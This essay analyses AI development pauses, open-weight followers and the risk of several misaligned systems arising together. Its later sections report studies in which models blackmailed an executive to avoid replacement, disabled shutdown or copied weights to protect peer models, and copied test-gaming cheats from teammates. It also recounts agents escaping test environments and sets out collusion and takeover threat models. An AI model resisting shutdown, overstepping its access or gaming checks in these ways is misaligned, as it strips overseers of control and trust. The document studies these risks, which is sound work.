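Anthropic did not match the August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 reports that after finding three escapes in security tests of its own models, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

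The company that had once promised to pause alone therefore paused less than the one that had made no similar promise. OpenAI's framework did require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but a visible failure of containment prompted both pauses. Carrying on at full speed would have had costs too, because such failures are expensive. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments.

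### Talking to competitors

A pause lasts longer if the closest rivals join it. In September, both companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. All the frontier companies had by then signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, though Axios observed that none of this amounted to stopping.

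American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

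A company that stops on its own, as OpenAI did, hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. The legal risk is greatest for a joint pause, which would also give everyone the most time. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies judge which conversations the government accepts, but it generally wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did.

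The US government has shown little interest in arranging a slowdown itself. In September, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". In the scenario *AI 2027*, the President refuses a treaty for much the same reason.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. To measure progress, they suggested *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to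 a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a company that held back would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

### From two weeks to several months

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a large developer can halt its most advanced training at short notice, keep its products running and later resume it. They also show that it will do so without waiting for a rival to agree. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They didn't stop all of OpenAI's progress, but even if they had, they would have used less than half of the roughly two months that separated it from Google in May.

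The September pause also had an obvious end. Engineers could find the gap in the network filter, block it and check that the block worked. A company that suspected its model of hiding its goals would have no such test, and after two months might not know how much work remained. Its managers would have to keep defending the pause every few weeks.

Short pauses may become routine. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Repeated pauses could eventually add up to months, but each would be to make a specific repair or finish a document. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would stay paused while a rival passed it.

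## How open-weight models and fast followers limit what a pause achieves

A rival that passes a paused leader can also publish its model's weights, and the leader can't reverse that by going back to work. This is the basis of an argument that a pause at the frontier can achieve only so much:

1. The leader pauses before it builds a model with some dangerous capability, such as breaking into company networks unaided.
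2. The best open-weight developer keeps working and reaches that capability some months later.
3. It publishes the weights. Anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. The pause has therefore kept the capability out of the world only for as long as the open-weight developer needed to catch up.

Even a joint pause by all the leading American companies would have this limit, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would still be working.

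A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals by trying the same task a few more times.

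### A worked example

Suppose the leader could have the dangerous model on 1 January. An open-weight developer four months behind, the average general lag in Epoch AI's May figures, would publish an equivalent on 1 May. The lag on hacking skills was 6 to 7 months in October, which would move publication to July. The table uses lags of four and six months and assumes that the follower's work doesn't depend on the leader's. The head start is the time between the leader having the capability and everyone having it.

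| Leader's pause | Delay before anyone has the capability (4-month lag) | Same (6-month lag) | Defenders' head start (4-month lag) | Same (6-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |

A 12-month pause delays the capability by only four or six months, and the remaining months delay only the leader.

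Under these assumptions, the weights come out on the same date whether or not the leader pauses. For each month the leader pauses before the follower catches up, defenders lose a month in which they could have used the leader's model to prepare. Such a pause can still give alignment researchers more time, but it doesn't stop criminals from getting the model.

These lags are historical, and the real catch-up time could be longer. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If so, the four-month limit would be closer to eight months.

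### Whether followers would slow down too

The table's main assumption is that the follower would keep its usual speed during a pause. If the follower gets much of its progress by distilling or imitating the leader's models, a pause slows it too and could achieve more than the table indicates.

Suppose the two developers normally move at the same pace, *T* months apart, and a fraction *f* of the follower's progress comes from its own work. If the leader stops and copying stops at once, then

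catch-up time = *T* / *f*.

A follower that is four months behind catches up in four months if it is fully independent, eight if half its progress is its own, and 16 if a quarter is. In practice the follower would keep copying for a while, which is why the earlier example, with a follower that did half the work itself, gave five and a half months instead of eight. The pause does delay public access when the follower is dependent, because the follower publishes later than it otherwise would have.

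Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than on general benchmarks. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 Chrome flaws, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, the model would have learned little about hacking from them.

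Other evidence fits this explanation less well. CAISI (2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, though blocked outputs should make it lag more in hacking. Kimi K3 also came out only three months after Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability, so Moonshot may just have needed more time.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests that a follower can learn hacking without the leader's outputs. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai presumably had access only to their public versions, whose safeguards may have lowered their scores, and Epoch AI still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months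 behind. Even so, Z.ai can continue this hacking practice during an American pause.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Kimi K3 shows Chinese companies can do more than follow fast, and that distillation contributed little to the model. Moonshot reports that its own changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. This is good evidence of independent engineering, but it doesn't show that Moonshot would have known what to aim for without American models. Interconnects also says that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach.

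Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead by finding a new approach, such as reasoning models, and others then work out what it did, reproduce it and catch up. In this account, followers depend on the leader for new directions but much less for improvements within a known one. A pause just before the leader finds a new approach could therefore delay everyone for a long time. If the pause came just after the leader released one, followers would still have plenty to reproduce and improve.

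Better evidence would separate dependence from independence more directly:

- **A long interruption.** If a leader released nothing for six months and open-weight models slowed markedly in the same period, that would suggest dependence. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were far too short for this.
- **Blocked skills.** If several followers kept lagging further in skills whose outputs the leader blocks, after having time to train on them, distillation would be a more convincing explanation.
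- **Controlled training.** A laboratory could train the same model with and without a rival's outputs and compare the results across many skills.
- **Original advances.** If a follower reached an important capability before any American company had shown it was possible, it could clearly progress on its own.

Until there is evidence that a leader could pause for much longer than the measured lag before followers catch up, it would be unwise to count on doing so. Chinese companies probably gain something from distillation and imitation, but they do too much of their own research for their progress to stop during a pause.

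### Why the limit differs for misuse and takeover

Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm, for example by attacking a hospital's computers. In a takeover, the harm comes from the AI system pursuing its own goals. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier can be dangerous if misused without posing a very large takeover risk.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between policies with frontier targets and those with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous amounts of compute. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Policies on misuse have fixed-capability targets, because a model that can help with such an attack is dangerous even if much better models exist.

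Reaching a given capability also takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Controls would have to become more invasive over time, even as they became less effective.

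Small cyberattacks using open-weight models are cheap. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one attempt to attack its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models they roughly matched. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. Threats to a whole country may be less of a concern. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a senior Zhipu AI (Z.ai) engineer's argument that most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has enough compute, already has better models.

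How much harm a published model does also depends on the defenders. If they have had a stronger model for six months, they may already have fixed the flaws the weaker one can find. Toner thinks relying on this head start works in some cases but shouldn't be the whole plan. The approach suits software best, because a fix can reach millions of machines in a day. A better model might design a vaccine against a virus that a weaker model helped to make, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone.

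In a takeover, relative strength probably matters more than absolute strength. A misaligned open-weight model six months behind the leader would face stronger systems, and if people control those systems, they could use them to detect and contain it. A pause by the leader gradually removes this protection. Once the follower catches up, no stronger system exists to contain its model. The leader therefore has to finish its safety work, or arrange some other protection, before then.

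This comparison assumes the leader's systems are aligned. If they are misaligned too, the lagging model is the smaller problem. It also assumes a takeover depends on being stronger than the opposition. If any system above a certain level could take control whoever opposed it, takeover would be a fixed-capability problem too, and the limit would apply as it does to misuse. Toner explicitly leaves takeover out of her argument for this sort of reason. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

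### What defenders can do with the interval

Toner calls the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation includes much more than using good AI against bad AI. For hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, since she isn't an expert in either field.

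*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents a closely related idea, arguing that policy focuses too much on changing what AI systems can do and too little on adapting to them. It calls a society's capacity to adapt *resilience*.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and Toner supports limited efforts to do so. The buffer also grows if forecasters predict the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. For example, Toner cites trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. If forecasters predict a capability three months before the leader has it, and open-weight models follow six months after the leader, defenders have nine months to prepare.

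In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to everyone. A developer can use its lead for defence in this way without stopping development. One of the organisations was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared, so Mozilla was probably not alone.

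A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders are exposed until they install it. AI makes that delay more dangerous. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight attacks that took full control of the machine.

By October an open-weight model could do some of this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender's head start therefore has to be long enough to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's machines. jyn's *A year to fix security* argues that programmes like Glasswing are running out of time and that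 getting fixes installed is the hard part. If a bug takes a month to find and fix and a hospital takes a year to install the update, even a seven-month head start leaves the hospital exposed for half a year.

The time left is easy to misjudge. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, which Axios takes as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3's strength was not in hacking, and Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months is still within Amodei's range.

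Anthropic has continued to restrict access. According to its November announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone with strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. In August, Z.ai restricted access much more briefly, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but few organisations could find and fix them all and install the fixes in that time, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released.

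Restricted release requires the leader to build the dangerous model, which a pause would delay. Building it early and lending it to defenders helps against misuse, because the open-weight version is coming anyway. But if the threat is takeover, building the model may be the dangerous step, and keeping it from the public doesn't protect anyone from a system that is already working inside the company. A leader has good reason to prefer restricted release if it is confident it can control its model. If it suspects the model of hiding its goals, the model might sabotage the work of the defenders who borrow it.

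### The case for open weights

Governments could try to make a pause more effective by stopping companies from publishing open-weight models. Some opponents of such a ban accept that these models could be dangerous. Interconnects calls the lag of open models "our natural buffer" and argues that an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. But it predicts that open models will eventually cross every important threshold, regardless of the law. A buffer of three, six or nine months is short, and heavy regulation might persuade people that they no longer need to prepare.

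A ban would also be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that controls on nuclear weapons required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were workable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Frontier training runs have a partial equivalent because they need large numbers of advanced chips, but finished weights are a file that anyone can copy.

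If only the United States banned open-weight models, the rest of the world would still have them. Interconnects expects that Americans would then be left with models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers elsewhere used unrestricted ones. Something similar happened on a small scale in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models prevented those models from helping.

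Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that the systems which stopped one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of another commentator, Papadatos, who thinks companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos has the stronger argument, because Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, and attackers will choose the slowest defenders.

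Open weights also offer benefits that have little to do with hacking. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Interconnects adds that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

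Open-weight models may also slow the leaders down. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called them "inherently decelerationist" because cheap competition leaves the leading companies with less profit to spend on the next model. Interconnects agrees that they have this effect and welcomes it, but doesn't expect it to be large. Open models would then both shrink the leader's lead and delay the most dangerous systems, and nobody has measured which effect matters more.

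The argument for treating open models differently is strongest for the few that are near a dangerous threshold. Amodei wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Testing open models before publication makes sense because developers can't take back the weights afterward. In August, however, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

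### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

How much open-weight models limit a pause depends on what a few companies decide to publish, and those companies have changed their policies before. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has moved toward closed ones. Zhipu AI's flagship model was closed in 2024. The company's product director told an interviewer that open release brought fame and then business, and that Americans would not otherwise trust a Chinese company's service. These commercial reasons could change as the companies become better known.

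Some Chinese developers already keep their best work closed. Cheung and Wang report that ByteDance doesn't publish its Doubao models and that Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who wanted the revenue.

The Chinese government has also become more interested in limits. Its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss restricting the most advanced models, according to reports in July. At a court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would generally not publish technology vital to national security.

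On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models containing restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but would exempt internet access to models running in China. That difference favours closed releases. The draft would ban exports of some technology outright, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, say companies could still export technology on the restricted list if they complied with the rules.

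So far the releases have continued. In July President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and Alibaba announced that its very large Qwen 3.8 would be open. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese laboratories said they were under no government pressure to close their models, though the report expresses doubt that this will last. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that less than a week after the October proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration that lets them publish models and license them abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

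Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China's government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. He notes that Xi's July speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches the internet closely. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models became a serious hacking threat to China.

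If Chinese companies did stop publishing their best models, a pause could delay misuse for longer, until American open-weight models caught up. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. American companies could still pause for only about as long as before without losing their lead, because Chinese developers would keep working on the same systems privately. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how close those developers were.

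## How narrow gaps can produce several misaligned systems at once

When developers are close together, it isn't enough for one of them to build a safe system. Suppose the leader builds the first system capable of taking control from people, and it takes *R* months for anyone to recognise the danger and stop the other developers. Every developer less than *R* months behind will also have built such a system by then.

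In May 2026, Google, Anthropic and Meta were between two and four months behind OpenAI. With those gaps, only OpenAI would have a dangerous system if the response took one month, but all four companies would have one if it took four months. The gaps may be different by the time anyone builds a dangerous system.

A "system" here is a trained model together with all its copies. A company might run a million copies, but they have the same weights and so probably the same goals.

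### The chance that at least one is misaligned

Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of being misaligned, independently of the others. They are all aligned with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

chance that at least one is misaligned = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.2, a single developer produces a misaligned system 20% of the time. With four developers the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and with eight it is 83%. (The 0.2 is only for illustration.)

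At the other extreme, all the developers use the same method, which works for all of them or for none. The chance of at least one misaligned system is then 20%, however many developers there are. The middle column below shows a case in between, where four developers share a single outcome half the time and get separate outcomes the other half.

| Outcome with four developers, *p* = 0.2 | Independent | Halfway | Fully correlated |
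|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned | 59% | 40% | 20% |
| At least two misaligned | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| All four misaligned | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

The average number of misaligned systems is 0.8 in every column. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one system is misaligned, but when one is, it is much more likely that all of them are.

A close race may also raise *p*, the chance that any given developer's system is misaligned, if it leaves less time for safety work. With four developers, an increase in *p* from 0.2 to 0.3 would bring the chance of at least one misaligned system to 76% if their outcomes were independent and 30% if they were fully correlated.

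### Why the failures may be correlated

Developers read the same papers, hire each other's researchers and train on much of the same text from the internet. Some also train on a rival's outputs. Theft produces the strongest correlation between their models, because a developer that steals a misaligned model's weights also gets its goals.

According to a 2020 argument, nearly all the advanced AI systems in use at one time will be about equally aligned. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use the first advanced system instead of training their own. A government that doesn't trust a foreign system may train one anyway, but it will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build later ones, which will tend to inherit its alignment or its faults. By the time more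 reckless developers come along, their systems will be too weak by comparison to matter.

This argument has held up only partly. Developers copy successful methods quickly, but the cost of training has not kept rivals out. The argument's last step also fails when gaps are narrow, because a reckless developer two months behind is still strong enough to matter.

Critics also objected that similar methods need not produce similar goals. Companies fine-tune their models on different data for different purposes, and a model's alignment may depend largely on this fine-tuning. The reply was that fine-tuning a very general system mostly shows it which task to do and leaves its goals as they were. Experiments on today's models can't settle this disagreement because it is about future systems.

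There is good evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

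Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because good models miss only the questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. But if the pattern holds for other kinds of failure, frontier systems will have the most correlated failures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some correlation is expected among any sensible forecasters, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all of them, so they would all be wrong in the same direction whenever something unlikely happened.

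Both results concern mistakes about facts, which are only indirect evidence about goals. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that one cause is the similar way companies all train their models on human feedback. Developers also use this training to shape how a model behaves, so a flaw in it could affect the alignment of every company's models.

Dung and Mai discuss a similar problem with safety techniques. Developers increasingly use several at once, so that one can still work if another fails. This helps only to the extent that the techniques don't all fail under the same conditions. If every company relies on the same set, a kind of misalignment that gets past one company's protections may get past everyone's.

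### What the other systems might do

The 59% is the chance that a misaligned system exists, and such a system would still have to overcome everyone else. If its developer's rivals are close behind, they have systems of about the same strength, and what those systems do could decide the outcome.

An aligned system might resist by spotting a break-in, warning people or helping them shut down the intruder's data centres. Its chance of success depends on whether attack is easier than defence. For example, a system that released an engineered virus could do enormous harm even if three equally capable systems opposed it.

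A system might also stay neutral. An aligned system does roughly what its developer wants, and few companies ask their products to police a competitor's products. It may also have no evidence of the danger, since a misaligned system can operate undetected inside its own developer's data centres for months.

A misaligned system might also bargain, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where a misaligned Chinese system trades its support for a share of space. That deal depends on the two sides being close enough in strength that neither wants a war. Finally, a second system might join the first, most likely because it is misaligned too.

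### Collusion and conflict between misaligned systems

Misaligned systems from rival companies share a strong interest in people losing the power to retrain them or shut them down. If the systems are built alike, they may also find it easier to predict each other and judge whether the others will keep their promises. Companies already use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, so a system could collude simply by failing to report something.

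Misaligned systems could also end human control without agreeing to act together. In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano describes a world in which many AI systems do important work such as running companies and enforcing the law. Some have learned to seek influence, and they obey only because people would switch them off if they didn't. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack makes a few systems malfunction. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which puts more systems in conditions unlike any they trained on, and these fail as well. Eventually, people can no longer correct the remaining systems.

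Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", the AIs would together be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from reversing course. People might not see this coming because, according to Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the systems would know far more about their fields than any person, think very quickly and be very numerous.

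There are also good reasons to expect conflict between the systems. Humans are built alike and still fight wars. Even two identical systems would be rivals if each wanted resources for itself. Two systems that overthrew human control together would have no court to enforce their deal, and each would have to worry that the other would turn on it.

People could also offer one of the systems more than it expects to gain from the plot. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at 10%. If they planned to split the winnings equally, each could expect an average of 5% of the total. A system that cared only about its average share should inform on its partner for anything above that, provided it believed people would keep their promise. People might find it hard to make that promise credible, since they could retrain the system once it confessed.

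How similar the systems' goals are also affects how much warning people get. A misaligned system that expects a rival with different goals to seize power first, or to replace it, has a reason to act before it is ready. An early attempt is more likely to fail, and people could learn from it. If the systems have similar goals, each can wait, because it loses little if another takes over. Highly correlated failures could therefore leave people with fewer allies and less warning.

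Collusion seems most likely while people still hold power, because the systems then share an opponent. Conflict becomes more likely once people have lost control, and it could be just as dangerous for people as collusion.

### Misbehaviour in several companies' models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) put Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four of its own models through 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each. In one, a model can access a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, but it would do much better at its task by breaking the promise. In another, the task is impossible, and the model can either admit this or claim to have finished.

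OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers" in how often models schemed, which meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it. The two best performers were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, but each company also had a weak performer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI designed most of the situations to catch its own smaller models.

The two best models, Sonnet 4 and o3, also failed in different ways in a separate test, where users tried to talk them out of their instructions for tutoring a student. Sonnet 4 held out against appeals to authority or sympathy but often gave in when users claimed that the rules had changed. o3 did the opposite. Their failures were therefore only partly correlated, and a trick that worked on one would often fail on the other.

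Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had similar results. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in a more extreme situation. Each model managed a fictional company's email and was instructed to promote American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and would replace it that afternoon, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Blackmail rates varied almost as much among Anthropic's own models as among all 16.

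Anthropic had deliberately made blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goal, and no model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind later traced such results largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language. The high rates are therefore poor evidence that these models have hidden goals, but they do show that the same unusual situation can trigger the same bad behaviour in models from five companies.

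*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more relevant to collusion. It tested eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model had to grade another model or manage the files containing that model's weights, and doing the job honestly would have led to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes did. Some inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server.

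Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open, refusing the task and calling it unethical. Models also protected other models that had been uncooperative, though less often.

Dawn Song, who led the research, does not know why the models shield others from shutdown. They may be playing a role or overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm. The fictional company in the tests was called OpenBrain, like the leading developer in *AI 2027*, which could have encouraged some models to act out that story. Whatever the cause, a model that behaves this way would be a poor safeguard against a misaligned rival, even if it did not seek power itself.

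### Cheating that spreads between agents

The systems in the calculation above are aligned or misaligned from the start. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents' behaviour changes when they see what other agents do. The 17 preregistered experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

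Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats had limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if the cheat had not yet been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

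Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one agent that always cheated. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

These results are weaker evidence about rival companies than the number of models suggests. OpenAI made five of the six models, and the 94% figure comes from just one, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for four-fifths of the agents. The live teams and networks consisted entirely of copies of Luna, so they are better evidence of how misbehaviour could spread inside one company, where thousands of copies of a model work on the same code.

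The one model from another leading company, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is some evidence against strong correlation between companies, but the ranking may depend on the test. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The habit also faded quickly. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An agent that cheats because its team seems to allow it is quite different from a system with a lasting goal.

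The experiments show how failures could become correlated after training. Agents from rival companies can meet in a customer's project or a public code library, where one company's agent could copy a bad practice from another's. Two small open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, so the tendency isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Nobody has shown that an agent could pick up a rival's long-term goals in this way.

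### One system with nothing to check it

A wide gap removes most of these problems. Only one system is strong enough to take over, so only one has to be safe, and its developer may have time to work on its safety. But if that system is misaligned, no other system of equal strength exists to resist it. Older models and those of trailing developers could still help monitor it, though it might learn to deceive them.

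Whether four comparable systems are safer than one dominant system depends on how much the other systems help prevent a takeover. Let *a* be the chance that a misaligned system takes over when it has no equal, and let *b* be the chance of a takeover when at least one of four comparable systems is misaligned. If each system independently has a chance *p* = 0.2 of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of the four is misaligned is 0.59. Four systems are then safer than one if 0.59 × *b* is less than 0.2 × *a*, so *b* must be less than about a third of *a*. If close competition raises *p* to 0.3 for the four systems, *b* must be less than about a quarter of *a*.

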